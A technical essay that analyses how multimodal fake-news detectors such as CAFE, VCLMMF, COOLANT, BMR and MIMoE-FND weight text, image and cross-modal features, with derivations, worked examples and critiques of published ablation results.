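A mismatched input is harder to detect than a missing one, because it can look normal by itself. *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (Rheude, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with Gated Symile, a retrieval model that uses two inputs to find the matching third one among many candidates. An earlier model, Symile, scores each candidate by multiplying the vectors of all three modalities position by position and summing the results, so one bad input can distort the whole score.

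The gate compares the candidate's vector with each of the other two and gives each a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. It then blends the original vector $e$ with a learned neutral vector $n$:

$$\tilde e = w\,e + (1-w)\,n.$$

When its gate gives an input a low weight, Gated Symile replaces most of that input with something uninformative. Rheude and colleagues tested the gate on artificial data in which inputs B and C each hold part of the information needed to find A. In a chosen share of cases, they replaced B or C with the same kind of input from another example. On average over six random seeds, the gate gave whichever of B and C was mismatched less weight than the other. When every case had a mismatch, Gated Symile found the right candidate 87% of the time, compared with 33% for Symile.

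They also trained a version with fixed weights. This is similar to mean replacement but stricter, because the rest of the model can adapt to the loss of variation. This version was right only 24% of the time on the artificial data. They also used medical records from 37,888 people in the UK Biobank, where the task was to match a person's blood proteins to their other data. Accuracy there was 64.5% with fixed weights, 65.7% with no gate and 68.2% with the full gate. So this gate passes a corruption test on artificial data, and the variation in its weights improves accuracy on real data too.

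Even so, Rheude and colleagues write that the gate weights are "not considered interpretable quantities", although averages can reveal broad trends. Their measurements support this caution, since B and C had average weights of 0.34 and 0.16 despite having symmetrical roles in the artificial data. The difference between these averages did not reflect reliability, although the change in the weights after a swap did.

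On a hospital dataset, laboratory tests had an average weight of only 0.37, which looks like heavy suppression. Yet the vectors before and after gating were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 (identical directions score 1). One likely reason is a second number, $\alpha$, which sets how strongly the gate acts. Before a final rescaling, the original vector's share of the result is

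$$\beta = 1 - \alpha + \alpha w.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2, for example, a weight of 0.37 still leaves the original vector with a share of 0.87.

The gate's success with mismatches also depends on having a third input. When B fits the candidate and C does not, the comparison identifies C as the mismatch. A post with only a text and a photograph has no third input to compare them against. We can tell that the cremation story and the smiling face don't belong together, but not which of them is unreliable.

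## How is cross-modal ambiguity computed, and what does the variational autoencoder do?

CAFE, Chen and colleagues' detector, estimates how far apart the story and the photograph are, and gives more weight to the cross-modal feature when the gap is large. It does not try to decide which of the two is unreliable.

Chen and colleagues were motivated by results on Weibo posts, where they examined detectors that used only the text or only the image. On 42.9% of posts, these unimodal detectors were sufficient and agreed with each other, so comparing text with image would add little. On 11.9%, they were insufficient. On the remaining 45.2%, presumably one detector was right and the other wrong. Chen and colleagues call the underlying problem cross-modal ambiguity, meaning that decisions made from each modality separately may disagree. They rely on the unimodal features when ambiguity is weak and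 on the cross-modal feature when it is strong.

However, CAFE compares two probability distributions rather than two decisions. It computes these distributions from the text and image features in several steps.

### Putting text and image in the same space

Features from a text encoder and an image encoder can't be compared directly, because the fifth number in one has nothing to do with the fifth number in the other. CAFE therefore starts with an alignment module, which maps both into a shared space. Chen and colleagues train it on a matching task built from real news. A text with its own photograph is a matching pair, and a text with a photograph from another real post is a mismatched one. The loss for a pair of aligned features $m_t$ and $m_i$ is

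$$L_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \cos(m_t, m_i) & \text{if they match,}\\ \max\big(0,\ \cos(m_t, m_i) - d\big) & \text{if they do not.}\end{cases}$$

Training therefore raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs until it falls below the margin $d$. Fake posts would make poor examples of matching pairs, since many of them combine a story with an unrelated picture. The task still assumes that every real post's photograph fits its text, which is doubtful for a news story illustrated with a stock photo.

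A fusion module then multiplies numbers from the aligned text feature by numbers from the aligned image feature to produce the cross-modal feature, $m_c$.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

To compute the ambiguity score, CAFE uses a variational encoder, which is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), to turn each aligned feature into a probability distribution. The text encoder is a small network that takes the text feature as input and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of a few hidden numbers. Each pair describes a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred at $\mu$ with a width set by $\sigma$. A second encoder, with its own learned parameters, does the same for the image feature.

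CAFE compares the two distributions by their KL divergence. Call the text distribution $p$ and the image distribution $q$, and suppose we draw a value $z$ from $p$. The ratio $p(z)/q(z)$ tells us how much more likely that value is under the text distribution than under the image distribution. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over many draws:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right].$$

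It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians it has an exact formula,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \ln\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_p} + \frac{\sigma_p^2 + (\mu_p - \mu_q)^2}{2\sigma_q^2} - \frac12,$$

and when there are several independent hidden numbers, their divergences add up.

Suppose the cremation story becomes a curve centred at 0 and the smiling photograph a curve centred at 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The first term is zero, the second is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and subtracting 1/2 gives a divergence of 0.5. The divergence also depends on the widths of the curves. With the same gap between centres, it would be 2 if both standard deviations were 0.5, and only 0.125 if both were 2. An encoder that produces wide distributions therefore makes a post look less ambiguous.

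The divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. If two curves have the same centre but standard deviations of 1 and 2, the divergence is 0.32 from the narrow one to the wide one and 0.81 the other way round. The second value is larger because the wide curve often produces values that the narrow one makes very unlikely. CAFE computes both directions and averages them, so the score doesn't depend on which modality comes first.

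### From the divergence to the weights

Before averaging, CAFE divides each divergence by a corresponding figure for the whole dataset. Let $p_n$ and $q_n$ be the text and image distributions of post $n$, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the averages of these distributions over all $N$ posts. The ambiguity score is

$$r_n = \frac12\left[\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_n\|q_n)}{\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\|\bar q)} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q_n\|p_n)}{\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\|\bar p)}\right], \qquad a_n = \operatorname{sigmoid}(r_n).$$

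CAFE then multiplies the three features by weights taken from the score and joins them end to end:

$$x = \big[\,a\,m_c,\ \ (1-a)\,m_t,\ \ (1-a)\,m_i\,\big].$$

A final network turns $x$ into a verdict of real or fake.

If the dataset-level divergence is 1 in both directions, the cremation post has $r = 0.5$ and $a = 0.622$. The cross-modal feature gets a weight of 0.622, and the text and the image each get 0.378.

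| Post's divergence relative to the dataset's ($r$) | Cross-modal weight | Text weight | Image weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Dividing by the dataset's divergence makes each post's score relative to its dataset, so the same post can get different scores in different datasets. Suppose every text in a dataset has its curve centered at 0 and every image has its curve centered at 1. Each post's divergence is 0.5, the dataset's is also 0.5, and every post scores 0.731. If all the image curves moved to 10, each divergence would rise to 50, but every post would still score 0.731. The size of a gap that is the same for every post therefore doesn't affect the score.

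### What the formula implies

The first row of the table is the lowest the score can go. KL divergence is never negative, so $r$ is never negative and $a$ is never below 0.5. Chen and colleagues describe CAFE as relying on unimodal features when ambiguity is weak. Yet even when the text and image distributions are identical, the cross-modal feature gets as much weight as the text or the image. At any higher score it gets more, by a factor of

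$$\frac{a}{1-a} = e^{r}.$$

The classifier may still rely mainly on the text, because the final network can rescale each feature. But someone who reads the weights as shares of the decision would conclude that the cross-modal feature contributed the most, or tied for the most, on every post.

A second property concerns the average. KL divergence is jointly convex, which means that averaging the distributions before comparing them can hide differences between the modalities but can never create them:

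$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q) \le \frac1N \sum_n \mathrm{KL}(p_n \,\|\, q_n).$$

The same holds in the other direction, so $r$ averages at least 1 over the posts used to compute the dataset-level figure. An $r$ of 1 corresponds to a score of 0.731, but the average score can be lower because the sigmoid flattens high values. If half the posts have $r = 0$ and half have $r = 2$, the mean of $r$ is 1 but the mean score is 0.69. The average of $r$ may also fall below 1 for new posts if the dataset-level figure comes from the training data.

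There is no such upper limit. For example, a dataset could have two posts, one with the text at 0 and the image at 1, and the other with the text at 1 and the image at 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. Each post has a divergence of 0.5. But the texts as a group have the same distribution as the images, so the dataset-level divergence, which is the divisor, is zero and the score is undefined. If the two groups were only nearly the same, with a divergence of 0.05, each post would have $r = 10$ and a score above 0.9999. This could matter in practice because the alignment module is meant to bring texts and images into the same region. As the two groups overlap more, the divisor shrinks, and ordinary posts might get extreme scores unless their own divergences shrink just as fast.

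The most important property for explanation is that text and image always get the same weight, as the last two columns of the table show. CAFE produces three weights for each post, but a single number, the ambiguity score, determines all of them, so they can't show whether the text or the image mattered more. The score also can't help the classifier choose between the modalities when only one unimodal detector is right, because it can only lower both weights together and leave the choice to the rest of the network.

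Duan, Hu and colleagues (2024) noticed that text and image are not interchangeable, so their detector keeps the ambiguity score but adds a separate weight for each. They set these weights by grid search, which tries a range of values and keeps the best. On Twitter, this improved performance by 1.6% over the same method without the separate weights. Grid search normally finds weights that suit a dataset as a whole, so the weights may reflect that text is usually more useful than images without identifying the posts where it isn't.

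A program that approximates the published formula may not have all these properties. The average of many Gaussians is not a Gaussian, so the dataset-level divergence has no exact formula, and a programmer has to estimate it or leave it out. Without dividing by it, the score depends on the absolute size of the post's divergence, and the guarantee about the average no longer holds. A programmer might also estimate each post's divergence from one random draw, as $\ln p(z) - \ln q(z)$. That estimate is correct on average, but individual values can be negative. For the two curves one unit apart, with one draw from each, the average of the two estimates would be negative about 24% of the time, and the score would then fall below 0.5. Chen and colleagues released code for CAFE, and anyone interpreting its scores should first check whether it divides by the dataset-level divergence and how it estimates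 each post's divergence.

### What a complete variational autoencoder does

So far, the variational encoders have only produced curves to compare. A complete VAE also has a decoder, a second network trained to rebuild the input from the hidden numbers $z$. In the VAE's probability model, each input $x$ arises from some $z$, and before any input is seen, $z$ follows a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior. The prior is usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

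Ideally, the encoder would output the exact distribution of $z$ for a given input, which is

$$p(z|x) = \frac{p(x|z)\,p(z)}{p(x)}.$$

The difficulty is $p(x)$, the overall probability of the input, which requires summing over every possible $z$. The encoder instead outputs a simpler distribution, $q(z|x)$, that approximates the exact one. The two are related by

$$\ln p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{what training maximises}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

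The last term can't be computed, but it is never negative, so the rest is a lower bound on $\ln p(x)$, also known as the evidence. *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning* (Wu and Goodman, 2019) derives a family of models for combined data, such as images and text, from such bounds.

Each of the two terms that training maximises gives the hidden distribution part of its meaning. The first, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder can rebuild the input from $z$. It would be low for an encoder that gave every text the same distribution, because the decoder could not distinguish a text about a cremation from one about a football match. The second, the prior term, falls as the distribution departs from the standard curve. Moving the centre from 0 to 1 lowers it by 0.5, and shrinking the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 lowers it by about 1.8. The encoder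 will therefore output a narrow curve only when the extra precision raises the reconstruction term by more than it lowers the prior term, so a narrow curve means that the input determines the hidden number precisely.

### What is left without reconstruction or a prior

CAFE has no decoder to reconstruct the text or image, and its stated loss has no reconstruction or prior term. The documentation for faknow, a software library that includes its own version of CAFE, likewise gives the training loss as cross-entropy, the standard penalty for wrong labels. CAFE uses KL divergence to compare text with image, never to compare either with a prior as a VAE does.

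KL divergence stays the same if we shift or stretch both distributions together, so it doesn't matter that nothing keeps them near zero. It matters more that nothing ties a distribution to the content of its own post. If the text encoder gave every post the same distribution, CAFE's training would penalise it only to the extent that classification got worse.

The labels reach the variational encoders through a single channel, the score $a$. Let $g_c$, $g_t$ and $g_i$ be the rates at which the classification loss $L$ changes with the three weighted features in $x$. Then

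$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = g_c \cdot m_c - g_t \cdot m_t - g_i \cdot m_i.$$

When this is negative, training pushes the score up, because the post would be classified better with more of the cross-modal feature and less of the other two. The formula contains no measure of whether the text and photograph clash. If the cross-modal feature were most useful on posts about celebrities, the encoders could learn to place the text and image curves far apart on those posts, even when the pictures matched the text. In this respect the ambiguity module resembles the learned gate in FND-CLIP, except that it has one free number per post instead of three.

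The alignment module gives the ambiguity score some of the meaning it otherwise lacks, because the encoders receive features in which matching pairs already point the same way. But the two encoders have different parameters, so they can map similar inputs to distant distributions or dissimilar inputs to the same one. How closely the score tracks real mismatch therefore has to be tested experimentally.

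Zhou and colleagues' paper on FND-CLIP describes CAFE differently, saying that it learns contrastively to minimise the KL divergence for news with correct image–text pairs. Such a loss would give the ambiguity score a firmer basis, because a low divergence would directly indicate that the image and text belong together, but CAFE's stated loss doesn't include it. The description may merge CAFE's matching task, which is contrastive but uses cosines, with its ambiguity score, which uses KL divergence but has no training target of its own.

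### MVAE, which does reconstruct its inputs

*MVAE* (Khattar, Goud and colleagues, 2019) had already applied a VAE, including its decoder, to fake news detection. MVAE encodes a post's text and image together into one hidden distribution. A decoder rebuilds the text and the low-level features of the image from this distribution, and a classifier uses it to decide whether the post is fake. The hidden representation must therefore keep enough information about both inputs for this reconstruction.

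MVAE has no ambiguity score. It learns one distribution per post, so it has no separate text and image distributions to compare or to derive modality weights from. CAFE does compare separate text and image distributions, but unlike MVAE, it does no reconstruction.

Combining the two is harder than adding a decoder to each of CAFE's encoders. If one VAE for texts and another for images each had a single hidden number for how cheerful the input is, the text VAE might put cheerful inputs at +1 and the image VAE might put them at −1. Both could still reconstruct their inputs perfectly, and the standard prior is symmetrical, so it wouldn't favor either arrangement. But with standard deviations of 1, a cheerful text and a cheerful photograph would have a divergence of 2, when it ought to be zero. The divergence is meaningful only if both modalities use the hidden numbers in the same way. A shared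 decoder could enforce that, for example by rebuilding the text from the image's hidden numbers as well as from its own.

### A 2026 detector with the same score

Four years after CAFE, the formula was still in use with the same omissions. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Fake News Detection Method Based on Contrastive Learning and Variational Autoencoder*, present a detector called VCLMMF. It computes the ambiguity score exactly as CAFE does, with both directions of KL divergence, division by the dataset-level values, averaging and a sigmoid. They explain the method with a standard Gaussian prior, but their training loss is

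$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + 0.2\,L_{\mathrm{SCL}} + 0.2\,L_{\mathrm{UCL}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and the other two terms are contrastive losses. None of them reconstructs an input or compares a hidden distribution with a prior.

The contrastive losses replace CAFE's matching task, and they may make the ambiguity score less reliable. The unsupervised loss, $L_{\mathrm{UCL}}$, pulls every text toward its own image and away from the images of other posts. It does this even for mismatched pairs like the cremation story and the smiling face, and Wu and colleagues observe that most fake posts have mismatched text and images. CAFE avoids this by building its matching pairs from real news alone. The supervised loss, $L_{\mathrm{SCL}}$, pulls together posts with the same label, so the score could reflect whether a post resembles other fakes, even when its text and image agree.

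Wu and colleagues are more cautious than Chen and colleagues about what the score measures. They call it an auxiliary signal for fusion and say it is not meant as "a comprehensive semantic consistency metric". One limitation they list is that a divergence between whole distributions may miss fine-grained mismatches, such as a photograph of the right kind of event in the wrong city.

Wu and colleagues also contradict themselves about what the score does. They write that a high score strengthens the cross-modal feature and weakens the unimodal ones, as in CAFE, but their printed formula does the reverse. It multiplies the text and image features by $b$, their symbol for the score, and the cross-modal feature by $1 - b$. For a score of 0.622, the text and image features would each get a weight of 0.622 and the cross-modal feature 0.378. Since the score is never below 0.5, the cross-modal feature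 could never get the larger weight. This is probably a slip in the formula, and the classifier might be just as accurate either way, because the later layers can adapt. But someone using the weights as an explanation would draw opposite conclusions from the two versions.

### How much the score adds to accuracy

Both detectors were tested on the same two datasets. The Twitter dataset comes from the Verifying Multimedia Use task at MediaEval, a series of benchmark competitions. It consists of tweets with images about particular events, including hoaxes, and the usual split has about 11,800 tweets for training and 1,400 for testing. Jin and colleagues assembled the Weibo dataset for a 2017 paper. Its fake posts come from Weibo's rumour-debunking service, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, verified its real ones. It has about 7,500 training posts and 2,000 test posts.

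The table gives the accuracy of each detector with and without its main components.

| Detector | Version | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFE | Complete | 0.806 | 0.840 |
| CAFE | Without ambiguity | 0.786 | 0.829 |
| VCLMMF | Complete | 0.904 | 0.896 |
| VCLMMF | Without the variational module | 0.881 | 0.852 |
| VCLMMF | Without contrastive learning | 0.842 | 0.840 |

Removing the ambiguity score lowered CAFE's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on Twitter and 1.1 on Weibo, or about 28 tweets and 22 Weibo posts. The standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.1 points for Twitter and 0.8 for Weibo, so the gains from the score are not much larger than chance variation in which posts were tested. Testing two versions on the same posts allows a more precise comparison than these errors suggest, but different random seeds add further variation. The drops in VCLMMF are larger,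 at 2.3 and 4.4 points. Accuracy was higher with the score in all four comparisons, so the module probably helps somewhat.

In another row of CAFE's ablation, the Twitter results without cross-modal fusion are identical to those of the complete model. If this is a copying error, there is no evidence about fusion on Twitter. If the figures are genuine, the complete model gave at least half the weight on every tweet to a cross-modal feature the task didn't need, since a model trained without that feature did exactly as well.

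Chen and colleagues also ran versions of CAFE with cosine or Euclidean distance in place of KL divergence. These distances compare two points, so they don't use the widths of the distributions that a variational encoder produces. The comparison can help choose a distance, but it can't show whether that distance measures a clash between text and image, because training can adapt the features to whichever formula is used.

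The results for VCLMMF call for some caution. Wu and colleagues split the data 7:1:2 into training, test and validation sets, but the accuracies they list for CAFE, 0.806 and 0.840, are the ones Chen and colleagues published. Wu and colleagues therefore appear to have copied CAFE's results instead of rerunning it on their own split. If they split the tweets at random, tweets about the same hoax could also have been in both the training and test sets, which would make the task easier.

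Some of the printed figures are also inconsistent. VCLMMF's precision, recall and F1 score for real news are 0.868, 0.941 and 0.903 on both Twitter and Weibo. These values fit the other Twitter results but not the other Weibo results, so the Weibo figures are probably a copying error. In a further test, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the texts of 250 real and 250 fake Weibo posts, leaving the images unchanged. They report an accuracy of 0.891, but the detector recognised 87.0% of the fake posts and 93.6% of the real ones, which on a balanced set gives an accuracy of 0.903.

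They credit VCLMMF's steady performance on the rewritten posts partly to the ambiguity score, which they believe makes the model less dependent on superficial features of the text. They did not report results on those posts for a version without the score, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

None of these ablations isolates the score's variation from post to post, which is the part that matters for explaining a single verdict. Removing the module removes both this variation and the overall scaling, and the retrained network can adapt to both changes. The mean-replacement test that Shu and colleagues applied to MRI models would separate the effect of the variation from that of the scaling.

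## How does the ambiguity score supervise attention weights?

CAFE and VCLMMF multiply their features by the ambiguity score or by one minus the score. COOLANT, Wang and colleagues' detector, uses the score as a training target. It computes its modality weights with a squeeze-and-excitation module like the one in FND-CLIP. During training, an extra loss called attention guidance pulls those weights toward values derived from the score. After training, the classifier uses the weights and no longer needs the score.

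Zhou and colleagues had criticised CAFE for calculating its weights by a fixed rule that training could not improve. Guidance is a compromise, because the labels can still move COOLANT's weights away from the rule. Wang and colleagues had also complained that such modules can't explain their weights. They present guidance as the solution and say it makes the process "more interpretable".

Four fake tweets illustrate the problem. One claims that a 36-year-old woman has had 14 children by 14 fathers, which is absurd even without the picture. A doctored photograph exposes the second, about a new species of fish in Arkansas. In the third, about a shark on a freeway, both the text and the image look false. The fourth tells a war-like story about a Syrian girl selling chewing gum, but its picture is cheerful. The clash between text and image exposes the fake only in this last case.

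### The target

Wang and colleagues call the ambiguity score $g$ and compute it with CAFE's formula, so it is never below 0.5. For the image, text and cross-modal weights $(a_i, a_t, a_c)$, the target is

$$[\,1-g,\ \ 1-g,\ \ g\,].$$

A post whose divergence equals the dataset's has a score of 0.731, so its targets are 0.269 for the image, 0.269 for the text and 0.731 for the cross-modal feature. These add up to 1.269, or $2-g$ for a score of $g$, so they aren't shares of a whole. Dividing each by the total gives shares of 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576.

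The target treats image and text identically, so it suits the chewing-gum tweet much better than the others. A useful explanation would point to the image for the fish tweet and to the text for the tweet about the 14 children, but guidance can't favor either modality. When one modality alone reveals a post's class, guidance can at most assign a low score, and at the lowest possible score all three targets are equal.

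COOLANT's image and text weights can still differ, but the difference has to come from elsewhere in training. Let $c_k$ be the rate at which the classification loss changes as weight $k$ increases. The guidance loss has a coefficient of 0.5, and if the model could set each post's weights freely, training would settle where

$$\frac{a_t}{a_i} = e^{\,2(c_i - c_t)}.$$

This ratio does not depend on the ambiguity score. If raising the text weight lowers the classification loss at a rate of 0.3 and raising the image weight lowers it at a rate of 0.1, the text weight would be about 1.5 times the image weight. Once the model classifies its training posts confidently, these rates become small and guidance moves the two weights toward equality. So when COOLANT gives the fish photograph more weight than the text, the ambiguity score cannot be the reason.

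### The loss as printed

Wang and colleagues measure the distance between weights and target by KL divergence,

$$L_{\mathrm{AG}} = \sum_k a_k \ln\frac{a_k}{g_k},$$

where $g_k$ is the target for weight $k$. They train the whole detector jointly on

$$L = L_{\mathrm{ITM}} + L_{\mathrm{CL}} + L_{\mathrm{CLS}} + 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{AG}}.$$

The first two terms align text and image, and $L_{\mathrm{CLS}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels.

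KL divergence is meant for distributions that add up to 1, but neither the target nor the sigmoid weights do. The published equations include no step that normalises either. Without that step, the loss is not lowest when the weights match the target. Its derivative with respect to $a_k$ is $\ln(a_k/g_k)+1$, which is zero at

$$a_k = \frac{g_k}{e} \approx 0.37\,g_k.$$

| Score $g$ | Printed target (image, text, cross-modal) | Normalised target | Weights that minimise the printed loss |
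|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.184, 0.184, 0.184 |
| 0.622 | 0.378, 0.378, 0.622 | 0.274, 0.274, 0.451 | 0.139, 0.139, 0.229 |
| 0.731 | 0.269, 0.269, 0.731 | 0.212, 0.212, 0.576 | 0.099, 0.099, 0.269 |
| 0.881 | 0.119, 0.119, 0.881 | 0.106, 0.106, 0.787 | 0.044, 0.044, 0.324 |

All three columns of weights have the same proportions, and later layers can compensate for a factor that shrinks every weight equally, so the classifier loses little. The shrinkage can, however, mislead people who read the weights. Under the printed loss, guidance trains the cross-modal weight toward 0.269 on a post with a score of 0.731, even though 0.269 looks low.

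The released code may differ from the equations in small ways that matter. COOLANT is written in PyTorch, whose built-in KL function puts the target first in the divergence. If the code passes this function the logarithm of the weights $a$ and then the target $g$, it minimises $\mathrm{KL}(g\|a)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(a\|g)$. With normalised weights, both divergences are smallest when the weights equal the normalised target. With separate sigmoids, $\mathrm{KL}(g\|a)$ falls whenever any weight rises, so minimising it would push all three weights toward 1 and favour no modality. Readers should therefore check whether the code normalises the weights before interpreting them.

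Even a correctly normalised loss can't make the weights follow the score closely, because the weighting module receives only each feature's average, while the score depends on whole distributions. Suppose two posts have the same three averages but scores of 0.5 and 0.95. Their normalised targets give the cross-modal feature 33% and 90% of the weight. The module must give both posts the same weights, and the guidance loss is lowest when the cross-modal feature gets 69%.

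### What trains the score

CAFE multiplies the features by the score, so the labels have some influence on the networks that produce the score. COOLANT's classifier never uses the score. In COOLANT's equations, $L_{\mathrm{AG}}$ is the only loss that contains the means and variances of the two hidden distributions. How these are trained, if at all, depends on whether the code lets gradients flow from this loss into the score as well as into the weights.

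If the code blocks those gradients, the score is a fixed target in each training step, as one would expect of guidance. But then the layers that output the means and variances are not trained unless they share parameters with other parts of the model. If they share none, their weights would stay at their random starting values, and the score would compare the text and image through two arbitrary transformations.

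If the gradients do flow, the score moves toward the weights while the weights move toward the score. The loss changes with $g$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{AG}}}{\partial g} = \frac{a_i + a_t}{1-g} - \frac{a_c}{g},$$

which is zero when $g$ equals the cross-modal feature's share of the total weight. Suppose the weights are all 0.4, so this share is one third. Training would push the score down toward its minimum of 0.5 by making the text and image distributions more alike, whether or not the picture fits the story. The score would partly record the attention it was supposed to explain.

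The printed loss also favours low ambiguity. With the weights at their best values, it equals $-(2-g)/e$, which is lowest when $g$ is smallest. If gradients reach the score, training can reduce the loss by lowering the score for posts in general. The dataset-level divisor, if the code includes it, limits this by keeping the average of $r$ from falling below 1. Normalising both the weights and the target would remove the bias, because the loss could then reach zero at any score.

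The features used to compute the score are another difficulty because COOLANT, like VCLMMF, trains them with a contrastive loss that matches each text with its own photograph, even when the two clash. Wang and colleagues recognise that this could do harm, so they add a softer loss, with a coefficient of 0.2, whose targets come from a matching task based on real news.

The softening is slight. Adding the two losses is equivalent to training toward a weighted average of their targets. Even if the soft target assigned zero probability to the smiling photograph belonging to the cremation story, the combined target would still assign it 1/1.2, or 83%. Training therefore pulls this mismatched pair together almost as strongly as a matched one, which may shrink the gap that the score is meant to detect.

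### What guidance adds to accuracy

Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured accuracy on the usual Twitter and Weibo test sets.

| Version of COOLANT | Twitter (1,406 posts) | Weibo (1,996 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.900 | 0.923 |
| Without guidance | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| Without the attention module | 0.875 | 0.904 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 0.871 | 0.896 |

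Guidance raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on Twitter, or about 8 tweets, and by 1.7 points on Weibo, or about 34 posts. The standard error of the complete model's accuracy is 0.8 points on Twitter and 0.6 on Weibo. But both versions classified the same posts, so it is better to compare the gain with the number of posts that only one of them got right. If there are $D$ such posts, chance would typically produce a net difference of about $\sqrt{D}$. On Weibo, the complete model made about 154 errors and the unguided one about 188. If they had 77 errors in common, $D$ would be 188 and chance would account for a difference of about 14, well short of 34. A similar calculation for Twitter gives about 12, which is more than the 8 tweets observed. The choice of test posts is therefore unlikely to explain the gain on Weibo, but could easily explain the one on Twitter.

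The Twitter result is even weaker because the tweets are not independent. Zhou and colleagues refused to use the dataset because they found that more than 10,000 of its posts share only 463 images and that over 70% of its tweets concern a single event. Wang and colleagues report one number per version and mention no repeated runs, so an unlucky random seed could account for some of the difference on either dataset.

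The two datasets also differ in which part of the weighting helps. On Twitter, unguided attention is 1.9 points better than no attention, and guidance adds 0.6. On Weibo, unguided attention adds 0.2 points, about four posts, and guidance adds another 1.7. Alignment seems to matter more than attention or guidance, because removing the contrastive loss reduced performance the most on both datasets.

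Even the gain on Weibo doesn't show that the ambiguity scores themselves helped, because any loss that keeps the weights away from extreme values might reduce overfitting. To test this, one could give every post the same target, such as the average, or shuffle the scores among posts. If accuracy stayed at 0.923, the gain would not depend on matching each post with its own score.

### The opposite rule

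A clash between text and image raises the cross-modal target in COOLANT but shrinks the cross-modal feature in FND-CLIP. The post about a knife attack has a similarity score of 0.341 and a cross-modal weight of 0.397, which multiply to an overall factor of only 0.14. The turtle post has a similarity score of 0.829 and an overall factor of 0.39.

Zhou and colleagues argue that when a text and its image are barely related, features that combine them may be mostly noise. This is reasonable for a news story with a stock photo, and Chen and colleagues' rule is reasonable for a story whose photo contradicts it. Shrinking the combined features doesn't remove the evidence of a mismatch, because the classifier can use their small size as a signal. Both rules can therefore produce accurate detectors, but a low cross-modal weight would mean nearly opposite things in the two.

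Similarity carries some information about the label. Zhou and colleagues found that on Weibo, posts with higher similarity were more often real. On Gossipcop, the share of real posts first fell as similarity rose and then climbed steeply. They do not claim that their weights explain the detector's verdicts, and they acknowledge that its output cannot show why it judged a post fake or which elements were suspicious.

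### Weights from each modality's own verdict

Ying, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bootstrapping Multi-view Representations for Fake News Detection*, doubted that the relation between text and image should control the weights at all. Their detector, BMR, examines three views of a post: the text, the meaning of the image, and low-level image patterns that may reveal tampering. For each view, a small classifier predicts from that view alone whether the post is fake, and another small network converts the prediction into the view's weight.

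One advantage is that the text's weight depends only on the text, so replacing the photograph can't change it. BMR also predicts how well text and image match, but it uses this score to scale a separate learned vector and leaves the cross-modal feature unscaled.

Weighting by single-view predictions worked well. BMR reached 91.8% on Weibo, averaged over five training runs, compared with 88.7% without reweighting. Ying and colleagues also tried an imitation of CAFE in which the matching score scaled the unimodal features. Its accuracy was 86.4%, worse than the 88.6% from using the three unimodal views with no cross-modal feature at all. (The F1 scores printed beside the 86.4% fit an accuracy of about 83%.)

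This result may be weaker evidence against CAFE's rule than it looks, because the imitation may not have followed that rule. Ying and colleagues write that CAFE penalises unimodal features when consistency is high, but CAFE penalises them when the distributions diverge, which should mean that consistency is low. If they built the imitation from their description, they tested the reverse of CAFE's rule. They also used a trained matching score instead of KL divergence.

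BMR's weights are hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues expected V-shaped curves, with high weights for views whose predictions were confidently real or confidently fake. Many of the learned curves were upside down, with the highest weights for views whose predictions were uncertain. An uncertain view may hold evidence that is useful only in combination, or the features of confident views may already have been large enough. A reader who took a high weight as a sign of strong evidence would often be wrong. Ying and colleagues nevertheless say that BMR provides a mechanism for interpreting the contributions of different representations. The single-view predictions, which the paper also displays, are easier to defend because each comes from one view alone.

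### Agreement and meaning instead of distributions

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) object in *Modality Interactive Mixture-of-Experts for Fake News Detection* that weighting by ambiguity "heavily focuses on statistical features" because it compares modelled distributions. Their detector, MIMoE-FND, uses two checks that are more concrete: whether separate text and image classifiers agree on the verdict for a post, and whether its text and image are similar in meaning according to CLIP.

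The first check uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that compares each prediction with the average of the two. This measure is closer than CAFE's own score to Chen and colleagues' definition of ambiguity as disagreement between decisions.

Fixed thresholds sort the answers into four categories, each with its own fusion network, or expert. During training, a gate learns to predict a post's category, and MIMoE-FND then uses the expert with the highest gate value. Extra losses discourage extreme gate outputs and encourage even use of the experts.

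The paper says the method improves interpretability and illustrates this with four fake posts, one sent to each expert. The divergences in this table follow from the reported predictions, where higher scores mean "fake".

| Category chosen by the gate | Text-only score | Image-only score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree, meanings differ | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.010 |
| Verdicts agree, meanings match | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.138 |
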